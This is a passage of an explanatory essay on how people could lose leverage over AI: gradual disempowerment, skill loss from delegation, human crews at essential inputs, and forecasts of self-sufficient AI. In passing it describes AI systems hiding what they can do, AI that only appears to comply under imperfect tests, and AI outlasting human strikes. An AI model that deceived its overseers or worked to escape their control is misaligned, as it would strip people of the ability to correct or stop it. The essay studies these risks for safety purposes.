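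AI could weaken all of these checks without any AI system seeking power. Competition would push companies to replace workers and governments to automate their armies. Wages now make up about 60 percent of American output and fund most consumer spending. As wages shrank, companies would have less reason to make what people want, and governments would rely more on taxing AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' work and taxes.

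Fixing one part of the problem can worsen another. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people could still buy what they need. But they would depend on the government for that income, and it would no longer need their taxes.

Many people might see little reason to object to their declining influence if crime fell, public services improved, and the economy grew quickly. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people could keep their votes while institutions came to treat human judgement as slow and expensive. Something similar could happen in ordinary work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use chatbots, considers teams of people and AI whose output no longer reflects what the people value. If those teams were more efficient, they would still win business from teams that used no AI.

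The argument depends heavily on historical comparisons, which don't all support it. Norway earns a lot from oil and remains a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were already strong when the money arrived. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also cautions that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment. Even so, the incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe already exist, and no society has ever run its government and economy with almost no human work.

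In this argument, the public can lose its influence while AI still needs people. A government might no longer need most citizens' labour but still need the technicians who maintain its data centres.

### Forgetting how to work without AI

People who rely on AI may lose the skills they would need to manage without it. In one study, students who used GPT-4 freely scored 17 percent lower than others on exams taken without it. In another, experienced doctors' detection rate for bowel growths fell by 21 percent after 12 weeks of working with AI.

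Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a model on such findings. *H* is people's skill, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of the work they delegate to AI. Skill changes at the rate

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The first part is learning, which requires practice and works best when people already have some skill. The second is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The constants *α* and *β* set the speeds of learning and forgetting, and *ε* is a small number that lets people slowly relearn a lost skill. People delegate more when AI is better than they are, so as they lose skill, they delegate more and lose still more skill.

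In simulations, people keep more than 80 percent of full skill when AI is less than 80 percent as capable as an expert. Their skill falls to 59 percent when AI reaches 85 percent of expert level, and to 16 percent when it reaches 90 percent. Breakdowns help preserve skill because they force people to practise. With AI at 90 percent of expert level, people have 2.7 times as much skill if it is unavailable a quarter of the time as they do if it never fails. In a separate model by Lo and Zhao, fewer people stay independent of AI as its failures become rarer.

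The evidence for skill loss is much stronger than the evidence for a sudden threshold. Park and colleagues say that existing data support their rates of forgetting, while the threshold is a hypothesis that follows from the form of their equations. They fitted each profession's rate to a single measured decline, which almost any falling curve could match. Their scale also puts GPT-4 slightly past the threshold in 2023, although they note that benchmarks may exaggerate how well AI does real work.

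Skill loss would weaken people's leverage over AI by making a shutdown more harmful to them. If doctors, engineers and grid operators could no longer work without AI, switching it off for a month might do more harm than whatever the shutdown was meant to stop. Manual workers may keep their skills for a while, since robots still do little of that work.

### Proposals for keeping leverage

Governments could require human crews at some essential inputs. In the six-function model, how much leverage this preserves depends heavily on which crews are human. If robots do every job except making chips, the AI lasts about two years after the chip crew leaves, because the robots wear out without new chips. If only the power crew is human, the AI stops five days after that crew leaves. A few human jobs at functions with short buffers could therefore preserve more leverage than thousands elsewhere.

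Once robots can do those jobs, however, the AI needs the crew only because the law requires it, and somebody has to enforce that law. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more such limits cost, the harder companies will try to get around them. Countries that accept the cost may also fall behind those that don't. The researchers expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. A small crew able to stop the AI could also use that power for itself or give in to threats. In an example Mohseni calculates, the group that controls what the AI needs stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost independent, but everyone else depends on the AI's goodwill much earlier.

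Regular practice without AI would make a shutdown easier to bear. American aviation authorities already recommend that pilots fly by hand more often. Park and colleagues estimate that one day in five without AI would preserve 31 percent of full skill, compared with 16 percent in their baseline. Productivity would fall by about 20 percent on those days, which would reduce overall output by about 4 percent. Even two days in five would preserve only about 53 percent of full skill. Practice also doesn't make AI dependent on people, so it helps only if people still have some way to stop AI.

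Cotra proposes tracking how many people AI needs, and Mohseni similarly recommends monitoring AI's dependence as well as its capability. Kulveit and colleagues would also measure AI's share of the economy and the share of major corporate decisions it makes. Monitoring would take fewer resources than the other proposals, but a falling headcount would not show whether the remaining workers were essential or easy to replace. AI systems might also hide what they can do, and attackers could use a public list of essential crews to choose targets.

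People could also use their leverage now to secure better terms for later. Mohseni recommends binding AI to future commitments while people can still halt its development, because a party growing stronger can't otherwise credibly promise to keep today's terms. But those commitments have to hold against an AI that may eventually outthink whoever enforces them.

Rewards for helpful AI and penalties for harmful AI also need careful design. In Lo and Zhao's model, very strong penalties combined with imperfect tests favour AI that only appears to comply. In one example, genuine compliance does best only if the penalty cuts an offending system's replication by 12 to 56 percent. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) likewise finds in simulations that both too little and too much governance can prevent stable cooperation.

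### Early through politics, or late and all at once

Most people could lose their leverage well before AI stops depending on human workers. Office work is easier to automate than repairs in mines and chip factories, so governments and companies may stop needing most people's labour while robots are still unreliable. The remaining leverage would belong to the owners of a few chokepoints, the governments that regulate them, and repair crews, who may be too well paid or too afraid to refuse to work. No published forecast estimates when most people would lose this political leverage, and there may be no clear date.

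The physical dependence could last much longer and then end suddenly, when robots replace the last essential human crew. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist by 2036, while Lee's median estimate is about 2076. People's leverage would weaken some years before the dependence ended, because an AI with large reserves could outlast a strike and use the time to learn the strikers' jobs.

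Pay would be a poor guide to how long people's leverage will last. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a simplified projection in which wages rise as automation begins, then collapse before it is complete. The last crews that AI needs could earn more and appear more powerful than ever shortly before they lose their power.
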